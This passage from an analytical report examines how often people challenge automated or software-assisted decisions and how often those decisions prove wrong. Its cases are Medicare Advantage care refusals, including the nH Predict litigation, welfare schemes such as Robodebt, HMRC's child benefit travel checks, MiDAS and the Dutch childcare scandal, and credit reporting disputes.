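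The companion study, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covered two kinds of facility that cost more. Insurers refused more than half of the requests for care in these facilities, and most appeals failed.

| What the figures count | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals wholly or partly successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
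| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Marketplace, in-network bills after treatment, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% |

Patients wait longer for care even when their appeal succeeds. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that an initial refusal delayed the requested care by five to six days on average. Many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

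One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing-facility requests. UnitedHealth owns it, but it also works for other insurers. It refused 14% of requests, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients or providers appealed. Because naviHealth issued more than half of all refusals, it accounts for much of the overall 95% reversal rate. But if patients and providers appealed the other refusals equally often, insurers still reversed about 92% of those appealed.

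NaviHealth has attracted attention mainly because of its prediction tool, nH Predict. In November 2023, patients and their families filed a proposed class action alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to refuse care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises earlier reporting by the health news outlet STAT that managers had told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If that is accurate, a human could sign each decision and still have little freedom to depart from the prediction.

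UnitedHealth disputes this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan for future needs. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) can approve care but can't refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who are supposed to review each patient's clinical information individually.

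No court had settled the question by August 2026. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, and they rest on plan documents that promised "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not its source code or data. The court postponed deciding whether the tool makes coverage decisions. According to the plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, expert reports and motions to certify a class were still to come.

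The 97% overturn rate therefore can't be attributed to the algorithm. It concerns requests for admission, while much of the argument about nH Predict is about when to stop paying for a stay that has already begun. The court also accepted UnitedHealth's evidence that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. Even for these facilities, naviHealth refused 68% and 73% of requests, respectively, more than insurers' own staff or other contractors did, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in the trade publication Becker's.

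The court's order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using the contractor and its tool together, this comparison can't separate their effects either.

The inspector general asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled them. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation remains open. This data would make contractors easier to compare, but someone would still have to record what the software recommended and whether the reviewer followed it.

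### Why insurers reverse so many of their own refusals

Even when an insurer reverses 95% of the refusals it reconsiders, nearly all of them may not have been wrong. The industry group AHIP, in a statement quoted by Becker's, objects that the studies ignored missing documents and other administrative reasons for refusals. For example, a hospital that sent an incomplete file may win on appeal by supplying the missing records.

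Medicare Advantage rules also give insurers a reason to concede. If an insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, whether or not the patient asks. Medicaid managed care and marketplace plans have no automatic medical review of this kind. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to look more closely at the first appeal, which could help explain their higher overturn rates.

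In its July analysis, KFF raises the less flattering possibility that insurers concede appeals to protect their plans' star ratings, which are public quality scores. A plan's rating suffers when the independent reviewer disagrees with the insurer, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to concede them rather than risk losing at the next stage. For nursing-facility requests, insurers conceded nearly every appeal, yet 83% of the refusals still stood. There is no proof that insurers plan this, but the figures are consistent with it.

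If automatic referral makes insurers check more carefully, a reversal is good evidence that the refusal was wrong. If it makes them abandon cases they might have won, some reversals are only concessions, and the number of successful appeals is too high even as a minimum estimate of wrong refusals.

Automatic referral can't be the whole explanation. It applies equally to inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, where insurers reversed only 43% and 36% of appealed refusals. And UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic medical review. Money may play a part, since insurers reversed the largest share of appealed refusals for skilled nursing facilities, the least expensive of the three. In traditional Medicare, the average stay in 2023 cost $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in inpatient rehabilitation and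 $43,000 in a long-term care hospital. But that is only three data points, and the medical criteria for the more expensive facilities may be harder to meet.

### What a random audit found

The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2022 report shows how many refusals were wrong, including those nobody appealed. The office drew a random sample of prior authorization refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts and, where necessary, physicians examined 247 of them to determine whether the request met Medicare's coverage rules, in which case traditional Medicare would probably have paid.

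| | Estimated refusals that week | Share of all refusals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible refusals | 12,273 | 100% | |
| Request met Medicare coverage rules | 1,631 | 13.3% | 8.9% to 19.3% |
| Met the rules, and the insurer reversed the refusal within three months | 343 | 2.8% | 1.4% to 5.7% |

So about 13% of refusals were wrong by this standard, at a time when insurers were reversing more than 80% of appealed refusals. Applying that overturn rate to all refusals would have overestimated the number of errors about sixfold because of the selection effect.

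In 2019, according to KFF, patients and providers appealed 7.5% of refusals and won just over 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 6% of all refusals. The audit estimated that 13.3% of refusals were wrong. If every reversal corrected a wrong refusal, appeals corrected just under half of the wrong refusals, and that is the most they could have corrected. Given the audit's margin of error, that maximum could be anywhere from about 31% to 67%.

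The audit also allows a more direct estimate, because the sample included refusals that insurers later reversed. Of the estimated 1,631 wrong refusals that week, insurers reversed 343 within three months, or about one in five.

Even that isn't all due to appeals. The report describes each wrong refusal in the sample, 30 in total. Insurers had reversed nine of them, seven after an appeal, one after an inquiry from the provider and one after a conversation between doctors. (Nine out of 30 is more than one in five, but the sample deliberately under-represented the insurers with the most refusals, and the published estimate corrects for this.)

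Patients or their doctors appealed 7 of the 30 wrong refusals in the sample (23%), and insurers reversed all 7. Only 7.5% of all refusals that year were appealed, so people do seem to have appealed wrong refusals more often than others, as Shavell's model would predict, but they still didn't appeal most of them.

These estimates rest on only nine reversals, so the true corrected share could easily be a tenth or a third. The two sources also cover different refusals, since the audit looked at one week at 15 insurers, while KFF's figures cover the whole year and all insurers. The auditors stopped counting reversals after three months, so they missed any later ones.

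New documents submitted on appeal complicate the comparison further. Insurers reversed about 6% of refusals on appeal, but the audit found that only 2.8% were both wrong and reversed. If the figures are comparable, perhaps half of the successful appeals involved refusals that the auditors wouldn't have called wrong. Appeals that supplied missing records would explain this. The ceiling of about a half is therefore much too high, and one in five is the better estimate.

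It was also not always clear which refusals were wrong. In 17 of the 30 cases, the insurer had applied its own clinical criteria, which aren't in Medicare's rules. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Others required an X-ray before a more advanced scan. CMS let insurers add criteria that didn't contradict Medicare's rules, but its guidance was too vague for the inspector general to determine whether some of these refusals were allowed.

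In the sample, insurers reversed all five appealed refusals that were based on criteria like the rule about canes and walkers. If the law doesn't permit such rules, the resulting errors are systematic, so reviewers might have been expected to repeat them on appeal. The refusal for the patient with the cane was not among those appealed, and it stood.

The 13% figure may be out of date, because since 2024 the law has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare. The 2026 studies can't replace the figure because they analysed refusal and overturn rates instead.

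The 2022 report also sampled refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received. An estimated 18% of these refusals were wrong, and insurers reversed about a third of the wrong ones within three months. Clerks made some of the errors, but many were clearly the fault of software that nobody had programmed or updated correctly. One insurer's system was supposed to send certain claims to a person for checking but didn't. It then treated a physical therapist in the insurer's network as out of network and refused a $108 bill. The insurer didn't notice until the inspector general asked for the file, and then found that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

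## How often did people challenge automated welfare debts and suspensions?

Software in health insurance mostly affects whether people get treatments they have asked for, but welfare agencies also use it to demand back money they have paid or to stop payments that households live on. Four cases give some idea of how often people challenge these decisions: Robodebt in Australia, a British check on child benefit that used travel records, Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The numbers mean little without a baseline, because few people may challenge welfare decisions even when humans make them.

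### Decisions made by officials

In Britain, claimants who disagree with a benefit decision must normally ask the department to look at it again, a step called mandatory reconsideration, before appealing to an independent tribunal. Around 2019, the Department for Work and Pensions reported that claimants had appealed roughly one in ten of its decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit for working-age adults, and that tribunals had overturned roughly one in twenty of all PIP decisions. Officials made these decisions after a health assessment. The total includes awards that claimants had no reason to contest, so they must have appealed a larger share of the unfavourable decisions.

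One in ten is probably higher than the rate for welfare decisions in general. The benefit can be worth thousands of pounds a year, and eligibility depends on a judgement about how far a disability limits someone, which leaves much room for dispute. People have less reason to go to a tribunal over a demand to repay a few hundred pounds.

Australian figures are less helpful as a baseline. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports 9,068 tribunal cases lodged against Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, in the eleven months to May 2024. That total includes disputes over child support and parental leave, and to calculate an appeal rate we would also need the number of decisions the agency made. Applying to the tribunal about a benefit is free, so fees can't explain low numbers of appeals.

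### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia pays many benefits by the fortnight and reduces each payment according to what the recipient earned that fortnight. The tax office's data covered much longer periods, often a whole year. Starting with a pilot in 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the tax data with what recipients had reported. If the tax office's total was higher and the recipient didn't supply better evidence, the department averaged that total across the period's fortnights, recalculated each benefit payment from the average, and demanded repayment of the difference. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year.

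Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and draws a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She reports everything correctly. The software averages her $13,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights, so it treats her as having failed to report $500 in each fortnight she was on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (an invented rule, but a typical kind), she gets a bill for $200 times 13, or $2,600, even though she owes nothing.

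Students were an obvious group to get wrong, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the inquiry, pointed out on the policy blog Austaxpolicy. But the problem was much wider. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), the law professor Terry Carney says the department's own data showed that only 7% of recipients had stable earnings from one fortnight to the next. (Carney is not a neutral observer. As a part-time tribunal member, he ruled against the scheme in 2017.)

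This was a systematic error, because the law required the department to use what people actually earned in each fortnight.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to find payslips that might be several years old, and if they did nothing, the scheme used the average. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from responding to the letters.

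Staff previously investigated mismatches by hand and raised about 20,000 debts a year. Without that investigation, the system could raise 20,000 in a week, according to inquiry figures cited in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026).

### One debt in 2,000

Carney reports a total of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The welfare appeals tribunal dealt with about 0.05% of those debts.

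Even that was hard to establish, because the department had never labelled its Robodebt cases. For the inquiry, staff had to search tribunal files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. They then divided the number of cases they found by the number of debts, not the number of people. If each case came from a different person, about one person in a thousand reached the tribunal, still roughly a hundredth of the rate for the British disability benefit.

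Far more people paid their debts than challenged them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the government recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Based on Carney's total of 526,000 people with debts, about seven in ten paid at least part of what they were told they owed.

These figures aren't a true uptake rate, because many people never reached the stage where they had a right to challenge. Before going to the tribunal, a recipient had to complete an internal review by a specialist officer. The department also insisted that the original decision-maker reconsider the case first, which the law didn't require. A recipient also needed a formal decision to challenge. Carney says the department deliberately avoided or delayed making one, so people either gave up or kept arguing with Centrelink, the department's benefits service.

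It is unknown how many people asked for an internal review, because searching files by hand was feasible for a few hundred tribunal cases but not for all the cases that had stopped at an earlier stage. According to figures it released in 2017, the department reduced or cancelled about 20,000 debts in the nine months to March of that year, at least forty times as many as the tribunal dealt with over the life of the scheme. Those corrections include cases where someone just sent in payslips, so they can't be counted as successful reviews. Even with those cases included, they amount to only about 2.5% of all the debts.

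The tribunal could not have handled a normal appeal rate. If people had appealed one debt in ten, it would have received about 79,000 cases, but an official told the inquiry that it made about 13,000 decisions a year.

### Was it 220 adverse rulings or 424?

Accounts of Robodebt differ on how often the tribunal ruled against the department. The figure is 220 in Carney's 2023 interview and around 210 in the 2026 article. The minister Bill Shorten told Parliament that the inquiry had found 424 rulings against the department, out of more than 500 cases that went to the tribunal (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Shorten's party had opposed the scheme, but he was citing a specific finding.

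The two numbers appear to count different things. The 424 are cases in which the tribunal held that the department was wrong to use averaging for all or part of a debt, while Carney counts rulings that the scheme itself was unlawful. A tribunal member could reject one person's averaged debt because their payslips showed different earnings, without ruling on whether averaging was legal. The overturn rate is therefore based on the 424 and comes to roughly four in five. The smaller number shows how often the tribunal told the government that the whole method was unlawful.

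The inquiry's count also fits the 0.05% figure fairly well. Five hundred cases would be 0.06% of 794,000 debts, and 424 would be 0.05%.

None of these debts had a lawful basis, so by the legal standard the error rate was 100%. Some recipients had probably still been overpaid, but an average couldn't show who they were or how much they owed.

### How the rulings stayed out of sight

The most important ruling came on 8 March 2017, less than six months after the scheme's online platform went live. It held that averaging was unlawful because it didn't provide enough evidence to calculate a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it continued to use averaging.

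That was possible because the tribunal heard welfare cases in two tiers. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that first-tier hearings took place in private and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the ruling public, and a loss there would have been hard to confine to one person's debt. The department kept the scheme by not appealing the few hundred individual cases it lost at the first tier. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

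Carney adds that the government didn't tell other tribunal members about these rulings or mention them in later cases. Each new appellant therefore had to win the same argument from the beginning, usually without knowing that anyone had won it before.

How much of this was deliberate is disputed. Carney calls the failure to appeal "palpably by design". Some of the evidence suggests indifference more than design. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she hadn't read the March 2017 decision, and that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year (about 33 per person). But the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records that she had passed a list of relevant rulings to the department's chief lawyer by April 2017. An updated list in May included the March decision, with a note that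 there were no grounds for an appeal. She accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct.

The evidence of concealment is stronger for the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. It had held legal advice since 2014 that averaging was unlawful. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, officials at first withheld the advice, then sent it and falsely explained that the scheme had been changed to address the concerns. The ombudsman's report relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and ministers then used the report to defend the scheme.

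### What ended the scheme

Two Federal Court cases, rather than individual tribunal appeals, ended Robodebt. Madeleine Masterton filed the first in February 2019. In May, as the case approached a hearing, the government wiped out her debt, which left nothing for the court to decide. It also reduced Deanna Amato's debt to zero, but it had already collected money from her and wouldn't agree to pay interest on it. Her case therefore continued, and in November 2019 the court declared her debt unlawful.

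The department stopped raising debts based on averages alone that month and ended the scheme in June 2020. It also reduced averaged debts to zero and settled a class action that year. The Federal Court approved a further settlement of $475 million in June 2026.

The court's decision came more than two and a half years after the March 2017 ruling. In the class action, a Federal Court judge said that many people would have been spared hardship if the government had listened to the tribunal, or had appealed so that a court could settle the question. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions and that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review.

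### Britain's child benefit suspensions

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), made a similar mistake in 2025 but corrected it much faster. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally lose it if they move abroad, but many don't tell HMRC, so it began comparing its records with Home Office data on international travel. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened.

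In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office looked for claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then excluded anyone whose payroll records showed that they were still working in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and found 61% of them ineligible. It took this as support for suspending payments at the start of an enquiry, although it had also suspended payments to 1,411 people who turned out to be entitled to them.

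When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, three things changed:

- It moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, because the experienced staff weren't available and it thought the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- It sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.
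- The Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of one. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun.

The travel data had known gaps. The records showed who intended to fly, so a family that cancelled its holiday could appear to have left for good. People who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin, or who came back by ferry, also seemed never to have returned. In some cases, the child had been born after the supposed absence.

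By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every one of them. By April 2026, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Claimants | Share of enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC found the claimant ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| HMRC confirmed the claimant was eligible | 8,829 | 37% |
| Payroll check showed continuing work in Britain | 5,327 | 22% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

As far as HMRC could tell, at least 59% of the people whose payments it stopped should have kept them. Some of these people may not have been eligible, because once the problems became clear, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The auditors think this probably lowered the standard of proof.

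The 38% is also uncertain because HMRC ended the benefit if a claimant didn't reply. Claimants originally had a month to respond, and HMRC later gave them four more weeks. The audit's figures don't separate people who never replied from those who replied but failed to prove that they lived in Britain. Some of the 9,010 may be eligible parents who never opened the letter or found the form too daunting to complete. HMRC had seen signs of this problem in the pilot, when so few claimants took part in the telephone interviews it offered that it dropped them.

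#### Formal challenges and phone calls

Claimants can ask for a mandatory reconsideration only after HMRC has ended their benefit. In April 2026, HMRC had 507 open cases that it had decided against the claimant and then reopened after such a request. Adding those to the 9,010 gives about 9,500 adverse decisions, so at least 5% of the people who received one challenged it. The true figure is higher if HMRC had already finished other reconsiderations, since those would appear in the table under their final outcome.

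Informal contact was far more common. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the 23,794 enquiries between August 2025 and February 2026. Many people probably rang more than once, so this doesn't mean that nearly everyone called. But the calls alerted HMRC to the problem. It handled calls equal to 4% of its active enquiries in the week of 15 September, and 19% by early November. HMRC also tracked complaints about child benefit as a whole, but these showed no increase and so would not have revealed the problem.

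Members of Parliament and the press took up the cases in mid-October. Within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, HMRC had stopped opening enquiries, set up a dedicated phone team, apologised and brought back a simpler payroll check. It ran that check on all open cases and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments without requiring those claimants to prove anything. Of the enquiries in which HMRC eventually confirmed that the claimant was eligible, it had finished 76% by then and 93% by the end of December.

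By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in every 280 whose payments it had wrongly stopped. The average payment was about £63. HMRC cites the low number of complaints and payments as a sign that claimants' experience was not so bad. This isn't convincing, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and most had just spent weeks trying to get their benefit back.

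HMRC told the auditors that it didn't use automated decision-making, because staff decided whether to suspend and end payments. If so, the rights that UK data protection law gives people against solely automated decisions didn't apply. But human involvement in the suspensions probably wasn't meaningful. HMRC had judged its temporary staff unable to interpret payroll records at the start of an enquiry, so they had little evidence beyond the travel match.

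HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now checks payroll records first and gives people at least a month to answer before it suspends payments. Someone who doesn't answer the first letter gets a second one and another month.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, sent the claimant a questionnaire and, if it received no satisfactory answer, could find the person guilty of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment. Many notices went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had gone back to work. Some first learned of the fraud accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30-day deadline to protest had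 passed.

An appeal rate would be hard to interpret even with a reliable count of appeals, because people who haven't heard of a right can't decide against using it.

The error rate is clearer, because the state reviewed old cases whether or not anyone had appealed. In a review completed in 2017, it found that about 85% of roughly 40,000 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong. (The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases.) The error rate was 44% for about 22,600 cases in which staff had played some part. Human involvement therefore didn't make the findings reliable, and the lower error rate may reflect other differences between the two groups.

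The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in the second half of 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. The 2017 settlement required the agency to finish reviewing its old findings. People who wanted damages as well as refunds had to wait for a separate class action, which settled for $20 million in 2024.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often the full amount for a year or more. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could be enough. From 2013, the authority used a risk model to choose some applications for closer inspection, and a foreign nationality could raise a person's score. Officials then made the decisions. The worst damage came from a rule that cancelled the entire benefit over a small fault, and officials applied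 that rule with or without the model.

In the Dutch case, unlike Robodebt, parents who appealed often lost. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Until then, more appeals would have done little good. The court later acknowledged that it should have abandoned that reading sooner.

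Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament did more to expose the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Carney, citing the Dutch scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, lists complicated rules and procedures and a lack of legal aid among the reasons review failed in such cases.

There is no error rate comparable to Michigan's. The government has accepted that it wronged more than 40,000 of the roughly 70,000 parents who came forward for compensation. Because those parents chose to come forward, the ratio doesn't show what share of all repayment demands were wrong.

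### The four cases compared

| | Formal challenges | Decisions later found wrong | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 0.05% of debts reached the tribunal; internal reviews unknown | All 794,000 debts lacked a legal basis | Just over three years from the online launch to the court ruling |
| HMRC travel data | At least 5% of those found ineligible asked for reconsideration | At least 59% of suspensions affected people HMRC then treated as eligible | About three months from the first suspensions to the mass reinstatement |
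| MiDAS | Unclear; many people missed the notice | About 85% of findings by computer alone, 44% with some staff involvement | About two years to stop; until 2017 to review old cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Unclear; courts rejected many appeals | More than 40,000 parents wronged; no reliable rate | Years, until the court changed its position in 2019 |

The rows measure slightly different things. A suspension is provisional, while a debt or a finding of fraud is meant to be final, so HMRC's 59% error rate isn't directly comparable with Michigan's 85%.

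The evidence doesn't show that people challenge software less often than they challenge officials. HMRC's figure of at least 5% is fairly close to the one in ten for the British disability benefit, given how different the decisions are. The rate for Robodebt is far below both, but the department made people go through extra steps before they could reach the tribunal and avoided making the decisions they needed to appeal. A fair test would compare Robodebt with the 20,000 debts a year that Australian officials used to calculate by hand, but nobody seems to have worked out how often people appealed those.

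The rate of formal challenge also doesn't explain how quickly each agency corrected its mistake. HMRC acted before most of its claimants had a decision to appeal. It helped that people quickly notice when a regular payment stops, so thousands rang within weeks, whereas a debt for something that happened five years ago is easier to doubt or to pay. HMRC also had less to lose by admitting the problem, because it could keep its travel scheme after fixing the checks, while the Australian government would have had to give up its scheme and the savings it had counted on. HMRC also already held payroll records that could settle thousands of cases at once, including those of people who had never called.

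## How often do people contest automated credit decisions?

Most recorded challenges in credit are disputes about data. Americans ask credit bureaus to correct millions of entries a year, but a correction at the bureau doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider a refusal. There are far fewer figures on how often people ask the lender itself for an explanation or a review, and the best come from two Polish banks.

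### From application to refusal

Suppose a woman in the United States applies online for a car loan. The lender's software requests her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's loans, credit cards and missed payments from the businesses they deal with. A scoring model turns the file into a number, say 605. The lender's cut-off is 620, so the software refuses the loan and sends her a notice.

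Two federal laws govern the notice a lender must send when it refuses credit, known as an adverse-action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must respond within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must give the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the act's regulation, failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau, disclose the score and the main factors behind it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. The lender must also state in the notice that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't explain it.

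Suppose she finds a $600 debt on the report that belongs to someone with the same name. She can dispute it for free, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. The bureau deletes the debt, and her score rises to 640, above the cut-off. But the lender doesn't have to reopen her application, so she applies again, and the lender records her as a new applicant and doesn't record a challenge.

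Her score could also be low even though everything in the file is correct, because she moved to the country two years ago and the model treats a short credit history as a risk. She would then have nothing to dispute. The model may well be wrong about people like her, but neither law entitles her to have a person reconsider the score or the refusal. Some lenders will do so if asked. She could also sue if she had evidence of unlawful discrimination, but that is far harder than filling in a dispute form.

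*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists what a person might want to contest in an algorithmic decision: the result, the inputs, the training data, the decision rules, and how the developers arrived at the model. A credit-report dispute covers only the inputs.

An applicant in the EU can ask for more at the later stages.

| Stage | What might be wrong | United States | EU |
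|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau's file | Someone else's debt, an old default | Dispute the entry | Ask for a correction |
| Score | The model misjudges people like her | See the score and its main factors | Get an explanation; contest the score if it largely decides the outcome |
| Lender's cut-off and decision | The lender ignores relevant circumstances | Get the main reasons | Get an explanation and ask for human review |

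### Disputes and complaints in the United States

The U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) reports that people contacted the three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) about 8 million times in 2011 to dispute a total of 32 to 38 million items on their credit reports. The credit bureaus settled about 15% of the items themselves and sent the rest to the companies that had supplied the data.

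The bureaus had files on more than 200 million people, so at most 4% of them disputed anything that year. The true share must have been lower, because someone with the same mistake on all three reports has to contact all three bureaus. Many of the disputes also came from people who had not applied for a loan, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of disputes per refusal.

People can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company but doesn't decide who is right. It received about 350,000 complaints on all subjects in 2019 and about 3.2 million in 2024, when more than four in five were about credit or consumer reporting. Some of the volume comes from credit repair firms, which charge people to get negative entries removed, and template letters have made complaining much easier, so the ninefold increase probably doesn't mean that credit reports got worse at the same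 rate.

The CFPB reported in January 2022 that the three credit bureaus had given relief in nearly 25% of the complaints it examined from 2019, but in less than 2% of those from 2021. It criticised the bureaus for dismissing complaints that they suspected third parties had sent. A drop this large in two years probably reflects how companies handle complaints more than how many complaints are justified.

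### How accurate are credit reports?

A better measure of the errors would start with people who haven't necessarily complained, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did in a study it sent to Congress in December 2012. It recruited 1,001 people whose credit scores resembled those of consumers in general, and a researcher reviewed each person's reports with them, 2,968 in all. Participants who found a possible mistake that could affect their score filed a dispute in the normal way. The researchers then obtained the reports again and had the scores recalculated.

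| Result | Participants | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Found a possible mistake that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| At least one bureau changed a report after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| At least one score changed | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a lower-risk band for car loans | 52 | 5% |

The mistakes in the last row come closest to wrong credit decisions, because a lender might have overcharged those 52 people or turned them down. Most of the other mistakes were too small to matter to a lender.

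About four in five participants who filed disputes (206 people) got some change. Some of them may have had accurate reports, because a bureau must delete an entry that it can't verify in time, even if the entry is true. A failed dispute doesn't prove that the entry was right, either. For a follow-up in 2015, the FTC went back to 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Of these, 84 still thought that at least some of the information was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up.

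The study and the 2011 dispute figures together suggest that most people with a possible mistake don't dispute it in any given year. If 26% of 200 million people had one, that would be 52 million people, compared with 8 million contacts. So at most about 15% of them disputed it, even if every contact came from a different person with a real complaint. This ceiling is rough because mistakes can stay on a report for years, giving people several chances to notice them. The study's participants also had an expert's help, and people who suspected a problem may have been more likely to take part.

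Newer evidence is weaker. In 2024, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their own credit reports. Of the more than 4,000 who did, 44% found at least one mistake and 27% found one that could hurt their finances. The volunteers weren't a random sample, nobody verified what they found, and the 44% includes minor errors such as a wrong address, so the results don't show that credit reports have become less accurate since 2012.

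None of these studies tests the scoring model. The immigrant with the short history would count as a person with a perfectly accurate report.

### SCHUFA: who made the decision?

In the US, a lender that refuses credit based on a credit bureau's report must tell the applicant that the bureau didn't make the decision. The German credit bureau SCHUFA made the same argument in the dispute behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), after refusing to tell a rejected loan applicant what data went into her score and how it was weighted.

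A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The woman, known in the judgment as OQ, asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and wouldn't reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender couldn't have helped her much either, because lenders generally don't know how a bureau calculates a score.

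The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. On that basis, the Court of Justice ruled that the score was already a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could get around the article by having one company calculate the score and another send the refusal.

Someone in OQ's position can now demand an explanation from the bureau, which is the only company that has the information. The bureau also needs an exception under Article 22 to produce such scores. If it relies on a national law, that law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the score. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's law on scoring was adequate, and the Court of Justice left that court to decide.

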